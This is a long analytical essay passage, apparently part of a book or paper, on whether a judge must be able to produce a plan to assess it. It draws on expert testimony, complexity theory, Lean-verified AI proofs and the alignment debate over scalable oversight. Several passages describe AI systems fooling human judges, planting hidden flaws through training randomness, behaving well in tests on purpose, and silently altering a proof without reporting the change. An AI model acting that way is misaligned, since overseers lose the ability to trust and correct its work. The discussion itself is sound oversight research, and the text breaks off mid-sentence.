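The clerk could judge the people who recommend the plan instead of the plan itself. Suppose a second planner looks at the sheet and tells him to reject it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably decide which of two rival experts to believe, and traces the problem back to the *Charmides*. His novice has no opinions about the subject that he trusts enough to use, and no time to become an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might still help the novice.

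When a novice hears experts argue, much of what they say will be *esoteric*, meaning that he cannot check whether it is true, and he will also struggle to tell how strongly it supports their conclusions. He can therefore seldom accept a conclusion on the strength of the argument for it. Goldman thinks the novice can sometimes use the argument indirectly. If one planner answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the novice has some reason to think that the first knows more. But Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show good coaching. The novice may also favour a planner who is willing to make things up, because he can see that a planner has replied but not whether the reply was any good. Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge faces the same difficulty.

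The novice might also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman shows with a short piece of probability theory why counting can mislead. Let $H$ be the claim that the route is safe, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts' believing it. Learning that the first expert believes $H$ multiplies the odds in its favour by $P(X \mid H)/P(X \mid \neg H)$. Learning that the second agrees multiplies them again by

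$$\frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}.$$

If the second expert is a disciple who believes whatever the first one does, both probabilities are 1 and his agreement adds nothing. Goldman points out that the same is true of someone who follows the first expert only 80% or 40% of the time, provided he is as likely to do so when the first expert is wrong as when he is right. But if he would agree with the first expert nine times in ten when $H$ is true and three times in ten when it is false, his agreement triples the odds of $H$. So the novice has to know how the experts came to agree, which is often hard to find out. The problem is probably worse with copies of one AI model that review each other's work, since they are likely to share many mistakes.

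Credentials and the opinions of "meta-experts", who assess other experts, have a similar weakness. An institution awards degrees to people who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. A planner's diploma is therefore evidence that he agrees with his examiners, and the clerk still needs a reason to trust the examiners.

Interests and biases are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Knowing only who paid for a study is therefore useful to a novice. It is much less useful if both experts have something to gain, or if a whole discipline exaggerates its results to attract funding. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what novices should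 do when every expert may be biased, or when they cannot tell which ones are, and suspects that novices are usually in this situation.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all for a novice. The novice can check some of the expert's past answers without knowing the subject, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy to check at another. Few people in 2000 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who cannot repair an air conditioner can see that it runs again after the repair. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things, when guessing among thousands of possible answers would have failed, must know something. The novice can then extend some trust to the people this expert trained.

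Judging experts by their track records is the best answer to the *Charmides*, and it explains how a town without medical knowledge can tell its good doctor from its quack. Goldman concedes that novices can only occasionally get the records they need, and that a juror, for example, cannot collect them. Someone approving plans faces the further problem that a record contains only the failures somebody noticed. For example, a planner who has been quietly dropping clinics from the route still has a perfect record at the depot if the vans always return on time.

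Goldman shows that someone with no skill in a subject can have good reason to believe that a plan is sound. This does not refute the production requirement, because having such a reason is not the same as judging the plan. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes between assessing an issue oneself and assessing the reliability of those who testify about it, and places Goldman's approach in the second group. All his novice's usable evidence concerns the experts' reliability, except in the rare cases where he can follow the argument itself. Like the clerk who accepts a route because Marta drew it up, the novice accepts a plan without judging it. Goldman also gives him two experts to compare, whereas the clerk usually has one planner and one sheet.

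### Learning to talk like a physicist

A person can also stop being a novice without learning to do the work. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *interactional expertise*, fluency in a field's language acquired by talking at length with its practitioners, from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that someone who has only the language can understand a practice as well as practitioners do "when it comes to making technical judgements". A society would have no word for chairs if none of its members could sit, but one member who cannot sit can learn from the others what a chair is. Their first example was Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as a woman almost totally disabled from birth who spoke fluently about the world.

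Collins was also thinking of his own case, which he recounts in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016). He began in 1972 by interviewing scientists who disagreed about whether one of them had detected gravitational waves. From the mid-1990s he spent long periods among these physicists, and by the end of the decade he was joining their technical conversations.

In one of those conversations, in 2000, Collins and Barry Barish argued about whether a plan was ready to carry out. Barish directed LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves with instruments whose arms were 4 km long. Collins told him that he could not build these $100 million machines with confidence until there had been more basic research on noise. Barish replied that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already reached the noise level they needed. Making the arms a hundred times longer would supply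 the rest of the sensitivity, and he regarded that as engineering. Collins could follow this well enough to argue back, but he had taken his objection from Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. A layman who can press an expert's objection is useful, but the exchange doesn't show that Collins could have found the objection himself or could tell whether Barish had answered it.

Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with an *imitation game*, a relative of the Turing test. A judge puts open-ended questions to a full expert and to someone who has learned only the field's language, and tries to tell which is which. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes the researchers on the best-known version, in which judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision. The researchers attributed this to colour-blind people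 having spent their whole lives among people who talk about colours. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* outlines a version on gravitational waves, in which a real expert questions a group that includes a sociologist. Collins took the sociologist's part in 2005 and passed as a physicist. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reports more generally that people fully fluent in a specialist group's language were indistinguishable in conversation from those who also had the practical training.

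From such results Collins and Evans formed the "strong interactional hypothesis", which holds that an interactional expert can in principle become indistinguishable from a practitioner in *any* test that involves language alone. They call it a bold conjecture that may be wrong. They say that when they began testing blind people in 2007 they did not really believe it and expected to find its limit, and were surprised when they didn't. They concede that it is hard to test, because researchers must show that those who pass learned only from talk and that those who fail had every chance to learn. Another researcher, Ribeiro, seems to have found that people with deeper practical immersion understand more. Collins and Evans reply that such people also hear more of the talk.

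A more basic problem with using the imitation game as evidence about judging plans is that it tests whether someone sounds like a physicist to physicists. A physicist can sound normal and still be wrong about whether a detector will work. A better test would have interactional experts and practitioners assess the same proposals in advance, and would then compare their verdicts with what happened.

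Even if the strong hypothesis is true, it does not refute the production requirement. A plan is usually a piece of language, so a judge in an imitation game could ask for one with a question like "How would you reduce the noise in a 4 km detector?" An interactional expert who was indistinguishable from a practitioner would give an equally good answer. He could not align the mirrors, but he could devise a comparable plan. Collins and Evans separate judging a plan from carrying it out, but the production requirement is about devising plans. Their work counts against it only if interactional experts can assess proposals that they could not have come up with, which the imitation game does not measure.

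This kind of expertise also depends on a community of people who do the work and talk about it. Collins and Evans suspect that a person who has learned the language of a field but cannot do the work will gradually lose that language without regular contact with practitioners. If an AI system devises a plan by methods that no human practises, the judge can learn the language only from the system whose plan he is judging.

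## When checking a plan takes less computation than finding one

A judge who can learn about a plan only from the system that devised it may still be able to check it, if the system gives him something he can verify for himself. Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and researchers can often use it to determine when checking a solution takes fewer steps than finding one.

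Adding the thirteen distances on the vaccine sheet takes the clerk minutes, whereas trying every order of the villages would take him years. There are $12!/2 = 239{,}500{,}800$ distinct round trips, even after halving the count because a loop has the same length in both directions. A computer using better methods than listing every route can find the shortest one for twelve villages almost at once. With sixty villages, the clerk would still have only 61 distances to add, but there would be about $4 \times 10^{81}$ round trips. Nobody has published a method for finding the shortest route that stays fast on every map as the number of villages grows.

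### Certificates

A *certificate* is a piece of evidence, supplied with a claim, that lets a judge confirm the claim by a short check. If the planner claims that some round trip is under 400 km, the list of villages in order is a certificate. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate. More exactly, a question is in NP if there is a checking procedure $V$ and a polynomial $p$ such that, for every case $x$,

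$$\text{the answer is yes} \iff \text{some } c \text{ with } |c| \le p(|x|) \text{ gives } V(x, c) = 1,$$

where the running time of $V$ is also at most a polynomial in the length of $x$. Here $x$ is the distance table together with the 400 km limit, $c$ is the ordered list, and $V$ is the clerk's arithmetic. A polynomial grows like a fixed power of the size, such as $n^2$, and so much more slowly than $2^n$.

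The definition limits only the work of checking. Finding $c$ may take any amount of time, and the method used to find it doesn't matter. This suits an overseer who doesn't trust the system, because a valid certificate is equally reliable whether or not the planner is honest.

*P* is the class of questions that a procedure can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Whether P and NP are the same is an open problem. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes it as the problem of whether people can also quickly solve the questions whose answers they can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ. If they are the same, anyone able to check routes in polynomial time could also find them in polynomial time, and the clerk's lack of planning skill would matter much less than it seems to.

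P versus NP was apparently still open on 28 November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of unpublished AI results. AI companies have announced two closely related results. Anthropic published a paper, credited to a Claude model, that claims to settle an algebraic counterpart of the problem. The paper says it does not settle P versus NP itself, NDTV reports. OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The hypothesis proposes a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve one basic problem in NP. If the disproof is right, some searches may be quicker than people had assumed, but they could still be far too slow to be practical. The gap between checking and finding therefore remains a widely held conjecture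 with no known proof.

### Certifying that no shorter route exists

Suppose the planner's route is 371 km long, and he now claims that no round trip is shorter. A shorter route would refute him, but his own route can't prove him right. Such questions belong to *co-NP*, the class in which every "no" has a short certificate. No known type of certificate is short for every true claim that a route is the shortest, and most researchers expect that none exists. Confirming that a route is within a length limit doesn't have this problem, because the route itself is the certificate.

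In some cases there may be a short proof that a route is the shortest. Every round trip arrives at and leaves each of the thirteen places, including the depot, once. The clerk can therefore add up the two shortest distances from each place, twenty-six numbers in all, and halve the total because each leg has two ends. No round trip can be shorter than the result. If the result is 371 km, the same as the planner's route, the clerk has proved that the route is the shortest possible without searching for others. More often the result will be lower, perhaps 340 km. Then he knows only that no other route could save more than 31 km, which may be enough for him to sign the sheet.

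The clerk could not have invented this method, but he has to understand why it works or take someone's word that it does. Certifying a plan with an argument someone else supplies therefore takes less skill than devising a comparable plan, but more than addition does.

No such argument is available for hidden harm, because nobody has a list of the harms it would have to rule out.

### Plans with many steps

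A route is a very simple plan because the planner chooses only an order. Researchers often describe richer planning problems in STRIPS, a notation from 1971. A STRIPS problem has a finite set of conditions, each either true or false, such as "the van is at the depot" or "village 3 has its doses". An operator is an action with preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and postconditions, which the action makes true or false. Driving from the depot to village 1 requires the van to be at the depot, and it makes "the van is at village 1" true and "the van is at the depot" false. A plan is a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to one in which all the goals hold.

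Checking a plan is simple. The judge starts from the initial state, confirms that the first operator's preconditions hold, applies its postconditions, and repeats this for each later operator. The judge then checks whether the goals are true in the final state. None of this requires knowing why the planner chose any of the steps. However, the check is reliable only if the operators are accurate. If they wrongly allow a van to cross a collapsed bridge, the check will accept that step.

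Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that determining whether any plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of questions that a procedure can answer using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class and at least as hard as anything in NP. Researchers generally assume that they are harder, although, as Bylander notes, nobody had proved even that PSPACE differs from P.

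The procedure behind half of this result uses little memory but can take a great deal of time. To find out whether a plan of at most $N$ steps leads from state $S_1$ to state $S_2$, it tries every possible state $S_3$ as a halfway point. For each one, it checks whether $S_3$ can be reached from $S_1$, and $S_2$ from $S_3$, in at most $N/2$ steps each. It splits each half in the same way until only single steps are left. For a plan of a million steps, it has to store only about twenty halfway states at once, but it may have to try an extremely large number of them.

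A plan can be too long to serve as a short certificate. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves, and a person checking one move per second without a break would need about twelve days. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves but barely lengthens the description of the puzzle. With 60 discs, checking the solution at the same rate would take more than 36 billion years.

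The judge could instead ask for the method. To move 20 discs, the solver moves the top 19 to the spare peg by the same method, then moves the largest disc to the target peg, then moves the 19 on top of it. Anyone who sees that this works for one disc, and that each larger case reduces to the one before, can approve the whole plan in a minute. Understanding the method also lets the judge solve the puzzle himself. This supports the view that judging a plan requires the ability to produce one, but only for judges who don't have time to simulate every step.

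Bylander also shows that plans can get long when operators can make conditions false. If operators can only make conditions true, every useful step adds something permanent, so the shortest plan has no more steps than there are conditions. The plan is then a short certificate, and the question is in NP. Real plans rarely have this property. For example, a van that drives to one village is no longer at another, and every leg uses up fuel.

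Being able to produce a plan that works does not mean being able to certify that no better one exists. In the blocks world, a toy problem about rearranging stacks of blocks, a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. A judge could check this plan by simulating it. But Bylander cites proofs by Gupta and Nau and by Chenoweth that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

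### Producing by trying everything

The best formal argument that judging a plan requires the ability to produce one is that a reliable judge can find a good plan by brute force. Suppose someone can reliably say which of two chess moves is better. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves. He can list them from the rules, run a knockout of 34 comparisons in at most six rounds, and play the winner. If each comparison is right 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the best move still wins the knockout about 94% of the time.

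Someone who can rank chess moves at a master's level can also play at that level, given time to compare every move. Someone who plays badly even with that much time therefore can't be a reliable judge of moves. The Go experts who at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a blunder fit this pattern, since they didn't rank it highly and wouldn't have chosen it.

A judge that can rank plans can find a good one by comparing every possible plan, but only if there are few enough to go through. With 20 steps and 10 options at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible plans, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. A judge could therefore rank any two finished plans perfectly and still have no practical way to find a good one. So ranking finished plans doesn't require the ability to produce one, if "able to produce" means producing one in the time available.

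The claim that judging a plan requires the ability to produce one is much stronger when the judge has to assess unfinished plans. Suppose the clerk could tell from the first few stops of any route whether he could still complete it within 400 km. He could then build a route himself. He would check each possible first village until he found one that worked, then do the same for the second, and so on, which would take at most $12 + 11 + \dots + 1 = 78$ checks. For the 20-step plan, 200 checks would be enough. Ranking chess moves is like this, because the value of a move depends mostly on the play that follows it.

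This matters for the training method of Farquhar and colleagues, in which an overseer estimates how much each step improves later prospects. An overseer who could do this reliably for every available step could choose good steps himself by trying each in turn. The AI would save him time, and it might also suggest options he would not have listed. Outside chess, the suggestions matter more than the time saved, because no rulebook lists the legal moves. The clerk may recognise at once that a single trip across the river is better than three, but he can't compare the single trip with other options if it never occurs to him. An overseer who is reliable only about the options he is shown can therefore still be a poor planner.

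### A program that stops

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives a counterexample to the idea that checking is always easier. A program *halts* if it eventually stops instead of running forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Suppose such a procedure, $H$, existed. Someone could then write a program $D$ that applies $H$ to $D$'s own code and does the opposite of $H$'s output. If $H$ outputs "halts", $D$ loops forever, and if $H$ outputs "runs forever", $D$ halts. Either output is wrong, so $H$ cannot exist.

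The example shows that an overseer who could easily have done the work himself may still be unable to check somebody else's version. It does not support the production requirement, because nobody in the example can judge such work in general, even though everyone can produce it.

However, the two tasks in the example are not well matched, because the writer can pick any program, while the judge must handle every program that anyone could write. The usual reply is that the judge can require the writer to choose a program that can be checked. For instance, the judge could require every loop to have a whole-number counter that decreases on each pass and can't go below zero. A program built only from such loops must halt, and a simple procedure can confirm that it follows the rule. The judge rejects all other programs, including many that would have halted.

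Often the producer already has the evidence that the judge needs. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is hard for anyone else to work out that the result is a product of exactly two primes. The person who multiplied them can name them. A schoolchild who is told that 7,387 is $83 \times 89$ can check it. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato make a related comparison in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*. They argue that finding sound claims about what a program does, such as "this counter is never negative", is harder than checking claims that someone else has supplied. Neither task is solvable for all programs, so supplying the claim helps the judge but doesn't guarantee an answer.

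A judge can also avoid borderline cases by asking for a safety margin. If the clerk suspects that the distance table is slightly wrong, he can ask for a route of 380 km instead of trying to decide whether one of 399.8 km is acceptable.

How well this works depends on what "checkable" means. The rule about counters is mechanical, so a dishonest programmer gains nothing by making a program *look* as if it halts. If the clerk only sends back sheets that confuse him, a dishonest planner will look for sheets that are wrong but not confusing. Insisting on checkable plans can also rule out good ones, even when everybody is honest. A planner may know from long experience that the lower road will hold in April but be unable to show it, and a clerk who demands evidence will reject a good route.

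### Proofs that nobody has followed

Producers can most fully meet the demand for checkable work in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write out a proof in complete detail. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks from basic axioms that the proof has no gaps, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems. The model that found the arguments also wrote each of them in Lean, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

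In October, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts in 372 families of related results (Business Standard, *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The release included Lean versions of about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites OpenAI's repository.

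People have to judge the remaining proofs by reading them, and they are having difficulty. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Infobae, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

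On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. According to Hindustan Times, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker on it and declared "full confidence" the next day. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* adds that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the chance that the proof is correct at 98 or 99%.

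A proof, like a plan, is a sequence of permitted steps towards a goal. If this proof is sound, people have good grounds to accept reasoning that none of them could have devised in the time available and that none of them has yet followed. Confirming that each step is permitted then does not require the ability to produce the plan, even in the weakest sense of that requirement.

The people who relied on the kernel still seem to have judged the proof themselves, as a clerk does when using a calculator to add up the thirteen distances. Trusting Marta seems different, because her reputation rests on other routes, while the kernel works through every step of this particular proof. The kernel is also small, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

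Certificates of this kind can take a lot of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the example of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model resolved in 2026. The written proof is 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean. The producer does most of this work, as an overseer would want, but a correct result may still arrive well before anyone can check it mechanically.

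### What the person still has to confirm

The kernel confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the one people care about. Suppose a programmer writes the clerk's standard in Lean as "the van visits all twelve villages and drives at most 400 km", and forgets to require the return to the depot. The kernel will then accept a planner's proof that his route meets the standard, even though the van ends the day 60 km from the depot with the unused doses getting warm.

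Hindustan Times reported in November that nobody outside the teams had yet said they had made this comparison for the Riemann proof, or for a paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that Alpöge and a colleague posted the same day. According to NDTV, the documentation for Anthropic's algebraic result acknowledges that no human mathematician has checked the proof, and that Lean does not establish that the encoded statements capture everything the paper claims.

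Good practice can make the comparison much smaller than the proof. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, warns newcomers not to trust an AI-written Lean proof just because it compiles, and recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using other tools to check the proofs against them. A reader can then focus on the statements and the definitions they use. The check must also rule out shortcuts. Lean's "sorry" keyword lets an unproved step through, and an author can add an axiom that assumes the result to be proved.

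A formal check also doesn't verify the explanation that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave an OpenAI model a false proof of a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0$ whenever $x \ge -1$. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors without noting the change and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that the code compiled would have concluded that their own argument was sound.

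Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's own work on the Navier–Stokes equations, published in September. At one point the paper states a bound that needs control over four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and reaches it by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code supports the theorem. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the code gives no assurance that it is right. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That is acceptable to someone who wants only the theorem. An overseer usually wants the explanation too, because he will use it to decide what else to trust, and here nobody has checked the explanation mechanically.

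Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, because the translator has to resolve every ambiguity. Like the halting result, this limits what a single procedure can do for all texts, and a person can still check one clear statement. Many number theorists who could never have proved the Riemann Hypothesis can tell whether a few lines of Lean state it correctly. To do this they need a firm grasp of the question, which their field has had since 1859. The clerk's standard hasn't had that long study, and whoever wrote it may never have heard of the nurse who rides to the thirteenth village on Tuesdays. Her clinic would be easy to add to the standard, but when nobody can state a goal precisely, the planner has nothing to certify, and researchers disagree about how well people can judge plans for such goals.

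## The dispute over open-ended plans and research proposals

Proposals for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, rarely come with a precise standard to check. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, nevertheless suggests leaving most of this research to AI and having people concentrate on evaluating it. He wants to build an automated researcher that makes progress faster than people can, and to discard any of its work that people cannot rigorously evaluate. His plan relies on the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it, in alignment research as in most other fields.

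### Leike's examples

Leike starts with formal problems, such as those in NP, where the judge checks that an answer meets a stated standard, but his other examples are less clear-cut.

People who play a sport badly can still tell who won (confirming) and who is ahead (ranking). Leike argues that a sport is only worth watching if the audience can judge it and few people can play it well. Fans of the computer game StarCraft, for instance, compare the players' units and economies. This is good evidence that people can rank performances they could not give. But fans mostly compare positions the players have already reached. Predicting which of two moves will work out better is closer to judging a plan, and weak players are bad at it.

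Choosing between two smartphones is also a ranking task, and it is much easier than building a better one. Leike contrasts phones with nutritional supplements, which often contain less of the active ingredient than the label claims, or contain something unhealthy. A buyer would need a laboratory to detect this, so bad products often flood the market. The supplement buyer has to rule out hidden harm, and knowing which pill he prefers does not help him do that.

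Employers spend far less time assessing work than their employees spend doing it. Leike argues that if these assessments were worthless, promotions and dismissals would be random, and companies that skipped assessments would do better than those that made them. Managers mostly rank people or compare their results with what the company needs, and they usually have months of results to judge from.

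Leike's last example is academic research, where reviewers confirm that a paper meets a vague standard. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write and that its reviewers spend about twelve hours on it in total. When the organisers sent the same papers to two committees, the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, interpret the conference's experiments less favourably, pointing out that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

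Both descriptions can be right. If two committees each accept a quarter of the papers at random, they will agree on 62.5% of them on average. If they agree on 77%, the papers that the first committee accepts and the second rejects still make up 11.5% of the total, or nearly half of the first committee's acceptances.

NeurIPS reviewers also mostly write such papers themselves. The example therefore shows that judging takes less time than producing, but it is little evidence about whether someone who could not write a paper could review one. The examples of sports fans and phone buyers are better evidence that people can judge what they could not produce.

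Leike lists some exceptions. For instance, writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is genuine. He also leaves open how much easier evaluation is when the judge can't see the work in use. If overseers fear that a program contains something harmful, they can't run it to find out, and rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the hidden flaw. This is a serious gap in the argument when it comes to plans, because someone has to judge a plan before anyone carries it out. Apart from formal problems and papers, all his examples let the judge see some results first.

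He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution independently. That would be bad, but it might still be true. And that person would mostly have to convince experts, so even if they could recognise the solution, a layman might not be able to.

### How hard it is to fool a judge

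Wentworth, who gave the halting counterexample, also argues that a system searching for alignment proposals that look good to a human judge will almost always find a bad one. Of all possible ten-page proposals that look good, only a small fraction are good, because being good is a further demanding condition.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied that the same argument applies to human authors. He agreed that fooling a judge is easier than doing good work if the judge only looks briefly. But he expects that good work soon becomes easier than deception if the judge spends a long time on the evaluation and well-informed critics look for flaws. He thinks imagining the research delegated to clever people without a conscience is more useful than counting documents.

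A short calculation helps to show what they disagree about. Let $g$ be the share of submitted proposals that are good, $t$ the chance that the judge approves a good one, and $f$ the chance that he approves a bad one. The share of approved proposals that are good is then

$$\frac{gt}{gt + (1-g)f}.$$

Suppose the judge approves 90% of good proposals and 1% of bad ones. If half of the submissions are good, about 99% of those he approves are good. If only one in a thousand is good, that figure falls to about 8%. To get it back to 99%, he could approve only about one bad proposal in 110,000. Christiano is right that the judge's skill makes a large difference, but Wentworth is right that a fairly good judge is not enough when good proposals are rare. A system that has learned what the judge misses will also raise the share of bad proposals he approves.

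In response to the point about human authors, Wentworth argues that they have more to go on than the finished text. An author can see how she reached her proposal and can partly show this to others. An AI system may think so differently from people that it would find it easier to fake a line of thought they can understand than to actually reason that way.

Leike himself doubts that unaided people could avoid accepting bad proposals. He makes the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He is also willing to reject many good proposals, because a system with more computing time can always write more. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a bug in a program, which is much easier to confirm once someone has pointed it out than to find. It will take experiments to find out whether such critiques are enough.

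### Defects that buyers miss

Wentworth reaches the opposite conclusion to Leike about consumer products. He thinks everyday goods are full of defects that the market doesn't remove because buyers don't notice them. One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which cools its own hot parts with air from the room and blows that air out of the window. Warm outdoor air then leaks in to replace it, which wastes some of the cooling. A second hose to draw in outdoor air would avoid the problem. But buyers feel the cold air coming out of the front and leave good reviews.

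Christiano disputed how bad this defect was and thought a buyer might sensibly accept it. If he is right, the buyers ranked the machines well enough despite missing a flaw. Ordinary use also reveals more of a smartphone's flaws than an air conditioner's. Owners are annoyed every day by a phone that runs out of battery by noon, but they don't feel the cooling that an air conditioner fails to provide.

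A buyer's failure to notice the air conditioner's defect is weak evidence that judging a plan requires the ability to produce one. To notice it, he only has to know that when a machine blows air out of a room, other air must come in, and he can know this without being able to design a compressor. However, he has to think of applying this knowledge, and nothing in the shop prompts him to.

### Goals that nobody can write down

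Suppose someone wants the refrigerator that will best serve her long-term values. She could not describe a procedure for finding it, even one that took unlimited computing time. So she has not posed a problem in the complexity-theory sense, and there is nothing definite to check a recommended refrigerator against. The gap between checking and finding in NP therefore does not show how hard it is to check a recommendation.

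Customers who commission software are often in this position. A customer with a vague idea for an app can say that what the programmer has made isn't right, but he may not know what to ask for instead, and he depends on the programmer to raise the questions he should have asked.

One reply is that people can recognise many things they cannot define. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call tasks without clear evaluation criteria "fuzzy". Saying whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, yet people do it reliably. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. So people may still be able to judge a goal that nobody can write down, as long as their mistakes don't all tend in the same direction.

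Bowkis and colleagues put much of alignment research in the hard group. They note that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence. Physicists corrected the mistake after later experiments exposed it. But an overoptimistic verdict on an AI system's safety could lead a company to deploy the system before anyone discovers the error, and the harm might be irreversible.

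A plan's scale also affects how easy it is to judge. A programmer can often review a colleague's finished feature faster than she could write it. But she may not know whether the product needed that feature, or whether the company should be making the product. Each of these judgements depends on a larger and vaguer goal than the one before.

### Plans that work through facts the judge does not know

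Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a more general reason for doubting that people can check the plans of a very capable system. People ask for such a plan because the system has information they lack, at the very least that these steps lead to the result they want. Without that information, they can't work out everything the steps will do. He compares them to people a thousand years ago who receive the drawings for an air conditioner. They might build it, but the cold air would surprise them because they don't know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature.

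Leike himself discusses similar cases. In one, a malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training it. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss the flaw in the training code. In another, a system predicts biological processes well but struggles to explain them. If it designs a drug, people can't tell whether the drug is safe without trials, and trials would not reveal very slow side effects.

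He answers that overseers should reject anything the producer cannot support. If a program relies on a large number being prime and the system gives no evidence for this, the overseers reject the program, even if the number is prime. If the system used a statistical test for primes, it can explain to them why the test works. Overseers will discard some good work under this rule, but he thinks alignment research can tolerate the loss.

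This answers a good part of Yudkowsky's argument. The recipients of the drawings could ask why the machine would cool anything, and test the explanation by letting compressed air out of a vessel. They could then judge a design they could never have invented. The argument therefore supports the claim that judges must be able to produce a plan only in the weak sense that they must be able to follow the reasoning once somebody explains it.

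Demanding explanations exposes unsupported claims, but it works less well for the hidden weakness because it doesn't reveal a danger that the producer has left out. The training code may come with a good reason for every line, and a reviewer who doesn't know that the random numbers can do harm won't ask about them. Overseers who accept only what they can follow also give up some of the plans they wanted a more capable system for, perhaps including the ones they most need.

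### Judging the work and judging how it was made

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, someone might check its equations or investigate how its authors work. Most real evaluation mixes the two. People often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research and not just to please them. They have less such evidence about an AI system, so they have to rely more on checking its output.

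Carlsmith sees two main ways to learn about an AI system's process. Researchers can study how its behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't, or they can examine its internal workings. A system that secretly seeks power might behave well in such tests on purpose, so researchers also have to rule this out. Evidence about the process can justify a person's trust in a plan even if they have no skill at planning. But a person who relies on this evidence, like one who relies on an expert's track record in Goldman's account, has not judged the plan itself.

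How much people can learn from the output depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith describes three kinds:

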